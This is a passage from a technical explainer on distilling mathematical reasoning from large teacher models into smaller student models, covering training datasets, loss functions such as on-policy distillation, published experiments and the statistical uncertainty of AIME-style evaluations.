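To build s1K, Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model. They removed faulty and easy questions, then sampled 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring longer traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME after training on s1K, compared with 36.7% after training on 1,000 random examples and 26.7% on 1,000 chosen only for variety. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more correct answer than s1K, but took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7. The test is too short to show whether the extra examples helped, as the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

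LIMO shows how much such results depend on the student model. Ye and colleagues trained two 32B Qwen models of the same design on the same 817 examples. Qwen2.5 reached 57.1% on the 2024 AIME, while the older Qwen1.5 reached 10.0%. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on more and better mathematical text. A few hundred good traces can apparently teach a capable model to use knowledge it already has, but they can't supply much of the knowledge a model lacks.

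Larger sets still brought improvements. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average from 54.2 to 69.4 with about 16,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, and the average kept rising up to 64,000 examples. In *OpenThoughts*, a 7B student improved as the data grew from 316 to 31,600 examples. The full set of 1.2 million examples, which also covers programming and science, trained a better 7B student than LIMO or an updated s1K did. A thousand examples is a reasonable first trial for a strong 32B student, but a 7B student is likely to need tens of thousands or more.

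| Dataset | Problems | Solutions | Main source of solutions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 817 | People and several models | Removed |
| s1K | 1,000 | 1,000 | Gemini Flash Thinking | Kept |
| OpenThoughts3 (mathematics) | About 53,000 | 850,000 | QwQ-32B | Kept |
| OpenMathReasoning | 540,000 | 3.2 million | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Removed |
| Nemotron-Math | 347,000 | 7.5 million | gpt-oss-120b | Removed |

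Some of the leading open sets in 2026 combine older problems with solutions from newer teacher models. *CoTranslator* (2026) describes two sets now in use. Nemotron-SFT-Math-v4 has 545,431 records, with problems from Nemotron-Math and solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro that match the reference answers. ODA-Math-460k merges several open collections after removing duplicates and test problems. A much larger set accompanies *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its 4.46 terabytes of mathematical solutions, rewritten texts and dialogues are meant for pretraining and are far more than most groups need for fine-tuning.

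Replacing old solutions can be worthwhile. Du and colleagues took 50,000 problems common to Nemotron-Math and an updated OpenMathReasoning, and trained the same student model on 264,000 solutions from each. The student scored 77.1% on the 2025 AIME when trained on solutions from gpt-oss-120b, and 59.4% when trained on solutions from a later version of DeepSeek-R1.

### Whether the traces must be right

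Li, Cao and colleagues damaged training traces to see which kinds of damage mattered. They started with 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each altered version. To test the effect of wrong answers, they used a similar number of incorrect traces instead. Changes to the order or number of steps affected only the long reasoning, not the tidy solution after it. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

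| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Two-thirds of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |

The student's performance held up when the traces contained many false statements but fell when the sequence of steps was broken. Training on traces with wrong answers gave most of the benefit of training on correct ones, and three AIME questions accounted for 2.5 of the 3.2 points separating the two. A trace with a wrong answer may still contain mostly sound steps, which could explain why it is useful. When the reasoning was deleted, the student did worse than before training, which is a further reason to prefer teachers that reveal their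 full traces.

The *OpenThoughts* experiments also found little value in removing wrong answers. They cut 63,200 generated solutions to 31,600 in several ways. Student models averaged 64.8 in mathematics after a random cut and 61.4 when a GPT model chose which solutions to keep. One possible reason is that verification removes more of the hard problems.

Answer checks ignore the steps, so some faulty traces pass, and they make up a larger share of the accepted traces on hard problems. Let *s* be the share of the teacher's traces that are sound, and *g* the chance that a faulty trace still ends in the right answer. If sound traces always give the right answer, then

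$$\text{faulty share of accepted traces} = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

Suppose *g*, the share of faulty traces that pass the check, is 5%. On an easy problem where 90% of traces are sound, about 0.6% of the accepted traces are faulty. On a hard problem where 10% are sound, the figure is 31%. The check is therefore least reliable on the hard problems that difficulty filters tend to keep.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems. The generator records which quantities each step should use, so a program can check the whole trace. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, using only valid traces and problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level.

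| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At the hardest level, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. In 384 of these traces, the arithmetic and form were correct, and the error was usually a step that used the wrong quantities from the problem. Someone rechecking only the calculations would have missed these errors.

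The 31.6% comes from tiny models solving iGSM problems, so it is not an estimate for large reasoning models. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to leading systems. Lucky answers are also much more common in iGSM than on the AIME. All iGSM answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and answering zero every time scores about 15%, while AIME answers run from 0 to 999.

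They also trained models on damaged traces. Scrambling the text in the first 10% of sentences left accuracy on 20-operation problems at 83.9%, although no trace the model wrote was valid. Scrambling 30% lowered accuracy to 43.5%, still well above the 18.0% of a model trained without traces. When each problem was paired with a trace from an unrelated problem, the model solved 81.7% of problems within its training range, fewer than the 87.6% solved by a model trained on answers alone.

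Some errors are therefore acceptable when a capable student learns from long traces. Answer checks are still worthwhile where the reference answers are reliable, because they take little compute and expose broken problems. For hard problems with doubtful reference answers, keeping some unverified solutions may be better than losing the problems. There is less evidence for very small students.

Formal proofs offer a stronger check when every step must be right. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Math-Proofs has about 550,000 statements in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and about 900,000 traces with proofs that passed. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used 15,879 hard problems from this collection to train a model to write and check proofs. The Lean compiler checks the formal proof but not the informal reasoning before it. It also can't detect whether gpt-oss-120b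 changed the meaning of the problems when translating them into Lean, so a valid proof may be for a different problem.

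## Training the student

Once the checked solutions are ready, the developer chooses a loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The main choices are whether the student trains on the teacher's text or its own, and whether training uses the teacher's probabilities or only its words.

### Learning from the teacher's text

Supervised fine-tuning uses the cross-entropy loss. Let *z* be a training example of *N* tokens, made of the problem followed by the teacher's trace and answer:

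$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \log p_S(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

Here $z_i$ is the *i*-th token, $z_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $p_S$ is the probability the student gives that token. The mask $m_i$ is 0 for tokens in the problem and 1 for tokens in the solution, so only the solution counts towards the loss. With natural logarithms, a solution token given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, and one given 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore focuses most on the teacher's tokens to which the student gave a low probability.

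### Matching the teacher's probabilities

If the teacher's probabilities are available, the student can learn to match them at every position in the teacher's trace. The usual measure is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, and $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give it after the same preceding text. Cross-entropy on text sampled from the teacher has the same target on average, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) points out, though discarding wrong answers shifts that target a little. Reverse KL swaps the two models:

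$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_{v} p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The swap changes which mistakes receive the largest penalty. Suppose a solution to the problem about Natalia's clips has reached "Half of 48 is 24, so", and the next token can only be "May", "she" or "April". "May" and "she" both lead to a correct sentence, while "April" starts a false one.

| | "May" | "she" | "April" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
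|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Spread-out student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL is much higher for the narrow student than for the spread-out one, because the narrow student rarely writes "she", which the teacher uses half the time. Reverse KL is higher for the spread-out student, because it often writes "April", which the teacher almost never does. If a student is too small to copy everything the teacher does, training with forward KL tends to make it cover all the teacher's options, while reverse KL tends to make it do one of them well.

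### Training on the student's own attempts

A student trained only on a teacher's text learns to continue only from what the teacher wrote. When it generates its own text, it has to continue from that instead, including any mistakes. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being something the teacher would never write, a 6,000-token trace has a 99.8% chance of containing at least one such slip. The student then has to continue from text its training didn't cover, which makes another slip more likely. Traces that include the teacher's own corrections help, but a small model makes different mistakes from a large one.

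On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text instead:

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|\hat{y}|} \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_T(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big) \right]$$

Here *x* is a problem, $\hat{y}$ is an attempt the student has just written, $|\hat{y}|$ is its length in tokens, and $\hat{y}_{<t}$ is the part before token *t*. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over problems and then over attempts.

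In practice, the student generates an attempt, and one forward pass of the teacher over it gives the teacher's probability for each token. The score of a token is $\log p_T - \log p_S$. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, the score is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did and negative if it gives a lower one. If the spread-out student above generates "April", the token scores −3.40, while "May" scores +0.36. Training then makes tokens with high scores more likely, and the student generates new attempts.

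Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The student treated it as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher's scores were lowest at the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

Scoring only the token the student wrote is noisy, while summing over the full vocabulary is more exact but takes far more memory. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compromises by scoring the student's 16 most probable tokens. The evidence on whether extra tokens help is mixed. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring one sampled token did about as well as scoring 4, 16 or 64 candidates. But in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026),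 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 36.4 in mathematics when trained with sampled tokens and 41.7 when trained with the teacher's top candidates.

Most of that gap came from mismatched tokens. For example, the teacher and student can split the tag that opens a reasoning trace differently, so the teacher gives a low probability to the student's first piece even though both models would write the same tag. When Fu and colleagues excluded such tokens, the sampled-token average rose 4.3 points to 40.7. Five AIME questions account for 3.3 of those points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

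### What each method requires

| Method | Text comes from | Teacher supplies | Shared tokenizer | Text-only service is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Teacher | Written solutions | Not needed | Yes |
| Forward KL on the teacher's traces | Teacher | Probabilities for many tokens at each position | Normally needed | No |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Probabilities for tokens in the student's attempts | Normally needed | No |
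| Reinforcement learning on answers | Student | Nothing | Not needed | No teacher needed |

A tokenizer divides text into tokens, and teachers and students from the same model family usually share one. Both methods that use probabilities normally require an open-weight teacher, although a service that scores text supplied by the customer would also work. For these methods, an open-weight teacher that a group reaches through a service that returns only text is no more useful than a proprietary one.

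### The Qwen3 cost comparison and its replication

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training smaller models in two phases. These students first learned from text written by larger Qwen3 models, then from the larger models' probabilities on the students' own attempts, a method called on-policy distillation. To measure the second phase, the Qwen team compared it with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8B student after the first phase.

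| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores in a tenth of the computing time. This saving in time depends on already having a trained teacher, and the Qwen team had used reinforcement learning to train its large models. The comparison is fair for a group that can download such a teacher. The report also says that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. It bases this on pass@64, which rose by one question on each exam, from 90.0 to 93.3 on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3 to 86.7 on the 2025 AIME.

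Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, repeated the experiment in October 2025. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, which brought the model to 60% on the 2024 AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each, raised this to 70%. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model, which worked slightly better as a teacher than the 32B model.

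The company estimated that matching the on-policy run's measured score of 70% by training on more of the teacher's text would take two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure assumes that the examples already exist, and the higher one includes the computation needed to generate them. Both are projections that extend a trend line from 400,000 examples to two million, and both count the larger 32B teacher's computation as part of the on-policy run.

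In a further trial, reinforcement learning took 70 steps to improve a base model, and on-policy distillation from the improved model back into the original took fewer than 10. Finding a good way to reason seems to take much more training than copying it. The company also trained a student on 5,120 attempts at a single problem, a limit involving cube roots. The student came close to its teacher's AIME score, so on-policy distillation may need far fewer problems than supervised fine-tuning.

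*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a modified method. The method raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 10 to above 41 within 150 updates, while reinforcement learning reached about 25 after 150 updates and 35 after 240. The teacher was an 8B model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

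### What the 2026 experiments changed

Neither comparison shows whether the benefit comes from the student's own attempts or from the teacher's probabilities. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated the two in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained 1B Llama students with 8B teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, and tried both directions of KL divergence on both the teacher's text and the student's.

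The best average accuracy was 72% when the student trained on its own attempts and 73% when it trained on the teacher's text. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The students also forgot more at the higher learning rate. Whichever text they trained on, their scores on unrelated tests dropped by 11 to 14 points at that rate and changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower one.

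A group with an open-weight teacher should try forward KL on stored traces first, since it is stable and doesn't require the student to keep generating new attempts. On-policy training helped with harder versions of Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but further reinforcement learning often removed that advantage. Piskorz and colleagues used tasks that need less reasoning than olympiad problems in their main experiments, but they report that their broader conclusions also held on tasks with longer traces.

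The choice of teacher matters at least as much. Li, Zuo and colleagues used DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model as the student and compared two teachers with similar scores. The student did not improve when taught by DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, the slightly stronger teacher. It closed more than 80% of the gap to its teacher when taught by JustRL-1.5B, which is the same 1.5B model after reinforcement learning. The 7B model probably had little new to teach because it and the student had learned from the same data.

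In another run, with JustRL-1.5B as the student and the 7B model as the teacher, the student lost all its gains from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored slightly higher. On-policy distillation moves the student towards the teacher's way of reasoning whether or not that is an improvement, so the student's score on a held-out test needs monitoring from the first training steps.

Training on the teacher's text first can make up for a poor match between student and teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 solutions from its teacher before starting on-policy distillation, and it did better throughout than a copy that skipped this step. The copy also had much less training, which may explain part of the difference. But the result is consistent with the practice of Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab, which had both trained in the same order.

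Text may also be the better way to supply missing facts. In the artificial tasks of *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), four students got more than 95% of their attempts exactly right when learning a new procedure, but about 30% or less when the answers depended on facts they had never seen. A student that has never seen a theorem is unlikely to write it in an attempt, so the teacher has little chance to reward it.

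On-policy distillation may mostly make a student more reliable at what it can already do. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives these scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 2024 AIME:

| Attempts per problem | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| 16 | 22.0 | 27.3 |
| 64 | 35.0 | 33.6 |
| 1,024 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

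Training made the student almost three times as likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the untrained model solved more problems. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program guessing at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would score 64% with 1,024 attempts. Luck is less likely to explain the crossover at 64 attempts, but the difference there is small.

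Developers have also started to combine methods. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes an open-source tool that can add a teacher's scores to an ordinary reinforcement learning reward. In a first test, a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing accuracy. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version with several specialist teachers that sends each problem to the teacher for its subject.

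### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher, so a developer who wants the student to surpass the teacher needs another training signal. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the student attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's score with the average score for that problem, then makes the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

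Some reinforcement learning methods train the student by comparing its attempts at the same problem, which gives no training signal if they all fail or all succeed. With eight attempts per problem and a 5% success rate, all eight fail on about 66% of problems. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of problems have attempts that all fail or all succeed. Distillation raises the success rate, which is one reason it usually comes before reinforcement learning.

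The Qwen team chose 3,995 problems for reinforcement learning on its large models. The problems were as hard as possible while still within the model's reach, and none had appeared in the earlier fine-tuning. Over 170 steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1. For the 8B student, reinforcement learning added 12.6 points on the same test but left pass@64 unchanged. Smaller distilled models can also gain from reinforcement learning, as JustRL-1.5B shows. A developer with a strong open-weight teacher should usually try on-policy distillation first and save reinforcement learning for when the student's performance is close to the teacher's.

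### Shortened traces for small students

Shortening long traces is another way to make them easier for a small student. *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) introduces P-ALIGN, which uses the student's own assessments to choose where to cut. The method splits a DeepSeek-R1 trace into sentences and prompts the student to assess whether the first half is enough to solve the problem. If the student's answer is yes, the method tries a shorter opening, and otherwise a longer one. This binary search finds the cut in a 200-sentence trace after about eight checks.

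The student then finishes the solution. If its answer is right, the teacher's opening and the student's ending become a training example. The answer check matters because the student may take over before it has read enough. The scores below are averages over two AIME exams, an AMC test and MATH-500.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 47.5 |
| Full traces | 36.0 | 48.3 |
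| First 32 tokens of each trace | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| P-ALIGN | 39.6 | 51.1 |

P-ALIGN did best with both students, but four AIME questions account for nearly all of its lead over training on full traces with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its lead on MATH-500 was 0.2 points. The method is worth trying when training on full traces gives poor results, but it hasn't been shown to work for students below 7B parameters.

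*Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (Silvestri and Cetin, 2026) instead uses truncated traces to prepare a model for a tight token limit. A frozen copy of the model reads its whole trace and answers. The student reads only the start of the trace, cut at a random point, and learns to match the copy's answer probabilities with forward KL. The method suits easy problems and strict limits. With 256 tokens for reasoning, Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K rose from 54.7% to 86.3%. With 8,192 tokens, its score fell from 94.5% to 93.6% on GSM8K and from 34.2% to 24.2% on Dolci, a harder set.

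### A small experiment with competition problems

In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (June 2026), Gaurab Baral and three colleagues at Northern Kentucky University describe a complete distillation they ran on Apple computers. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1 and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compressed to four bits per parameter. The 671 problems came from the university's annual John O'Bryan Mathematics Competition for students and covered 2011 to 2025.

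One DeepSeek-R1 agent wrote a solution to each problem, a second compared the solution's answer with the official one, and the team kept only the correct solutions. The reported teacher score is 91.40%, although 594 correct answers out of 651 is 91.2%. The team used DeepSeek-R1 through a service that returned no probabilities, so it trained the student with cross-entropy on the text.

The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the student's parameters and trains a small addition to some of its weight matrices:

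$$W' = W + BA$$

Here *W* is a frozen matrix, and *B* and *A* are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. *W* has 3,584 rows and 3,584 columns, so it holds 12.8 million numbers. At rank 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they hold about 57,000. The team trained 11.5 million parameters in all, or 0.15% of the model, and used at most 12.3 GB of memory.

A first run lasted 1,000 iterations, with four examples in each. The validation loss is the loss on problems kept out of training.

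| Iteration | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.928 |
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

After iteration 200 the student was overfitting, or memorising its examples instead of learning anything general. By then it had seen 800 examples, only one to two passes through the data. The team then trained five new copies for 200 iterations each, with different random seeds.

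| Model | Competition problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 64.67% | 70.1% |
| After 1,000 iterations | 67.59% | |
| After 200 iterations, mean of five runs | 69.43% | 73.1% |
| Teacher | 91.40% | 94.0% |

The five runs were consistent, with 451 to 453 correct answers each. But the competition scores cover all 651 problems, including those from the years used for training, so the gain of 4.76 points doesn't show how well the student handles new competition problems. The paper also says that all 594 correct solutions went into training, which would include solutions from the test years, 2024 and 2025. A separate score for those two years would have shown how well the student handles new problems, provided they were held out of training.

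MATH-500 is the better evidence because none of its problems were in the training set. The student gained 3 points on it, or about 15 questions, but remained far behind its teacher. That is a believable but modest improvement from training on a few hundred solutions.

The team also read 197 wrong answers. The reasoning had failed in 118 of them. In another 63, the mathematics was right but the checker couldn't parse the answer, for example because a fraction was not in lowest terms. The other 16 were rounding or type mismatches. A better answer parser might therefore have raised the score more than the training did, though it would have raised the untrained student's score too.

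### Signs that training is failing

| Sign | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss rises while training loss falls | Overfitting | Go back to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss |
| The student repeats a phrase until it runs out of tokens | Loops in the traces, or attempts too long for the teacher to score well | Remove looping traces and shorten the attempts |
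| Many answers stop at the length limit | Traces too long for the student or the limit | Raise the limit for one test, then try shorter traces |
| Scores stay flat during on-policy distillation | The teacher reasons too differently or has nothing new to teach | Fine-tune on the teacher's text first, or change teacher |

Validation loss is a useful warning, but it is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In the O'Bryan experiment, the loss more than doubled between iterations 200 and 1,000, while accuracy fell by less than two points. It is safer to save several checkpoints and test each on held-out problems than to rely on the loss alone.

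Repetition is easy to miss in on-policy distillation because the loss can stay low while the student repeats itself. Once a student has written the same sentence several times, the most predictable continuation is the same sentence again. Fu and colleagues found that the teacher also gave the repeated tokens high probabilities, so the loss barely penalized the repetition. Counting repeated phrases in a sample of the student's attempts catches this.

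Training can also break down when the student's attempts are long. Li, Zuo and colleagues got the best results with maximum lengths of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens, while runs with 10,000 and 15,000 broke down late in training. The breakdown began at the ends of the attempts and spread towards the start. The teacher gave less useful guidance late in an attempt. When it took over from the student after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher.

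A tight length limit can greatly reduce a student's accuracy. In the O'Bryan experiment, accuracy fell from 69.43% without a limit to 61.9% with 400 tokens and 41.9% with 100, on a slightly smaller set of problems. To find out how much the limit matters, researchers can stop the reasoning at the limit and prompt the student for an immediate answer, as Silvestri and Cetin do. If many of these forced answers are right, the student had already done the mathematics and was using its tokens on unnecessary text.

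## Measuring how much mathematical ability the student gained

A student's gain is the difference between its scores before and after training, measured under the same conditions. Published results often give only the later score. To judge the gain, a reader also needs to know the starting score and roughly how much scores vary by chance, and needs some reason to believe that the student hadn't already seen the test problems.

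### The DeepSeek-R1 students and their successors

DeepSeek trained all six of its students on the same collection of about 800,000 examples and applied no reinforcement learning to them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores:

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, most frequent of 64 answers | MATH-500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 |
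| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 |

The 7B student's most frequent answer was right as often as the 32B student's, although its single attempts were much less accurate. Much of the larger student's advantage on this exam is therefore that it reaches the right answer more consistently.

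*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives the starting scores missing from the table for the two smallest students. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5B model rose from 11.3% to 28.7% and the 7B model from 20.7% to 52.3%. The paper's independent tests of the finished students produced scores close to DeepSeek's own, which supports these gains.

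DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of their 32B student, by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 |

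The AIME difference is nearly eight questions out of 30. As with the Qwen3 cost comparison, the result favours distillation only for a group that already has the teacher. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes a smaller version of the experiment, which trained the same base model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023.

Other groups' students show how much the amount of training data matters. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several students that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 12.3% on the 2024 AIME. The s1 project's 7B student, trained on an updated set of 1,000 examples, reached 19.0%. The OpenThoughts project's first two 7B students reached 30.5% and 53.0%, and its later student, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 53% on the 2025 exam. Moshkov and colleagues trained students on OpenMathReasoning and reported 2024 AIME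 scores of 61.6% for a 1.5B student and 76.5% for a 32B one. Their 1.5B student scored more than twice as high as DeepSeek's, which started from the same Qwen model.

These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, reports results from a mock AIME covering 2024 and 2025 on its page *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*. DeepSeek's 32B student scored 56% and the best model scored 100%, so contests at this level can no longer separate the strongest teachers. Small open models have also improved. In 2025, the Qwen team's 8B student scored 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, slightly above DeepSeek's 32B student. In Griot and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the newer Qwen3.5-9B beat Llama-3.1-8B by 11 to 15 points when both trained on the same full traces. The 2025 scores remain useful because researchers have retested those models thoroughly.

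### How much of a difference is chance

The two AIME papers for a given year contain 30 questions. If a student attempts each once and gets half of them right, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091$$

or about 9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 18 points either side, from 32% to 68%. The same score on MATH-500 would have a standard error of 2.2 points.

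Repeating the test removes only part of this uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the student's chance of solving problem *i*, *n* the number of problems and *k* the number of attempts at each:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{1}{k}\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}\right]$$

The bar means an average over problems. The first term comes from the choice of problems, and only the second shrinks as *k* grows.

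DeepSeek's 7B student scores close to 50% on the 2024 AIME, so the standard error of a single run is about 9.1 points. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, its score had a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. Because variances add, the choice of problems contributes about 6.6 points. Averaging ten runs would therefore lower the standard error to about 6.9, and a thousand runs would hardly lower it further. When two models take the same exam, some of the uncertainty from the choice of problems cancels, so a comparison between them can be more precise than either score.

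A model's score depends on test conditions as well as training. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each, and scores on the 2024 AIME varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, also changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed them by up to 8. Two evaluation programs gave DeepSeek's 1.5B student the same score, 26.6%, but gave the s1 project's 7B student 22.2% and 17.7%. A low limit on output length or a missing chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, also reduced scores.

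Many published gains are smaller than these effects. Several groups trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student further with reinforcement learning, and one, OpenRS, reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three OpenRS models with ten seeds and found gains of only 0.2 to 2.6 points over the starting model on the 2024 AIME. Of the models trained this way, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks, with its 2024 AIME score rising from 28.7% to 37.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces gave more consistent gains. All the distilled students except one later OpenThoughts model beat the ordinary instruct model on every benchmark where both had scores.

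### Style without ability

An older objection to distillation is that students copy a teacher's style but gain little of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that training had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT on tasks the training data didn't cover heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy, and the raters hadn't noticed. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from a better base model than from more imitation.

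Mathematical distillation avoids some of the conditions behind that failure. The training data covers the same kind of task as the test, and Gudibande and colleagues also saw imitation work better in that case. Unlike a short factual answer, a long trace shows a procedure, including how to test a guess and when to abandon an approach. The base models are also stronger. LIMO worked far better with a newer Qwen model than with an older one, which fits Gudibande and colleagues' conclusion about base models.

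Checking the traces is probably less important than these differences. The student model trained by Li, Cao and colleagues got most of the usual benefit from traces with wrong final answers. Checked answers matter more in the evaluation, where they prevent a wrong answer from getting credit for its confident tone.

Very small students can learn to write "wait" and "let me check" without getting better at checking, so counting such phrases is a poor measure of progress. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found that reinforcement learning made a 1.5B model much more accurate even though it used fewer reflective phrases than before.

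### What pass@k measures

A higher pass@1 can mean that a student solves new problems, or that it solves familiar ones more reliably. Pass@k helps to tell these apart. To estimate it for one problem, researchers draw *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* attempts includes at least one of them:

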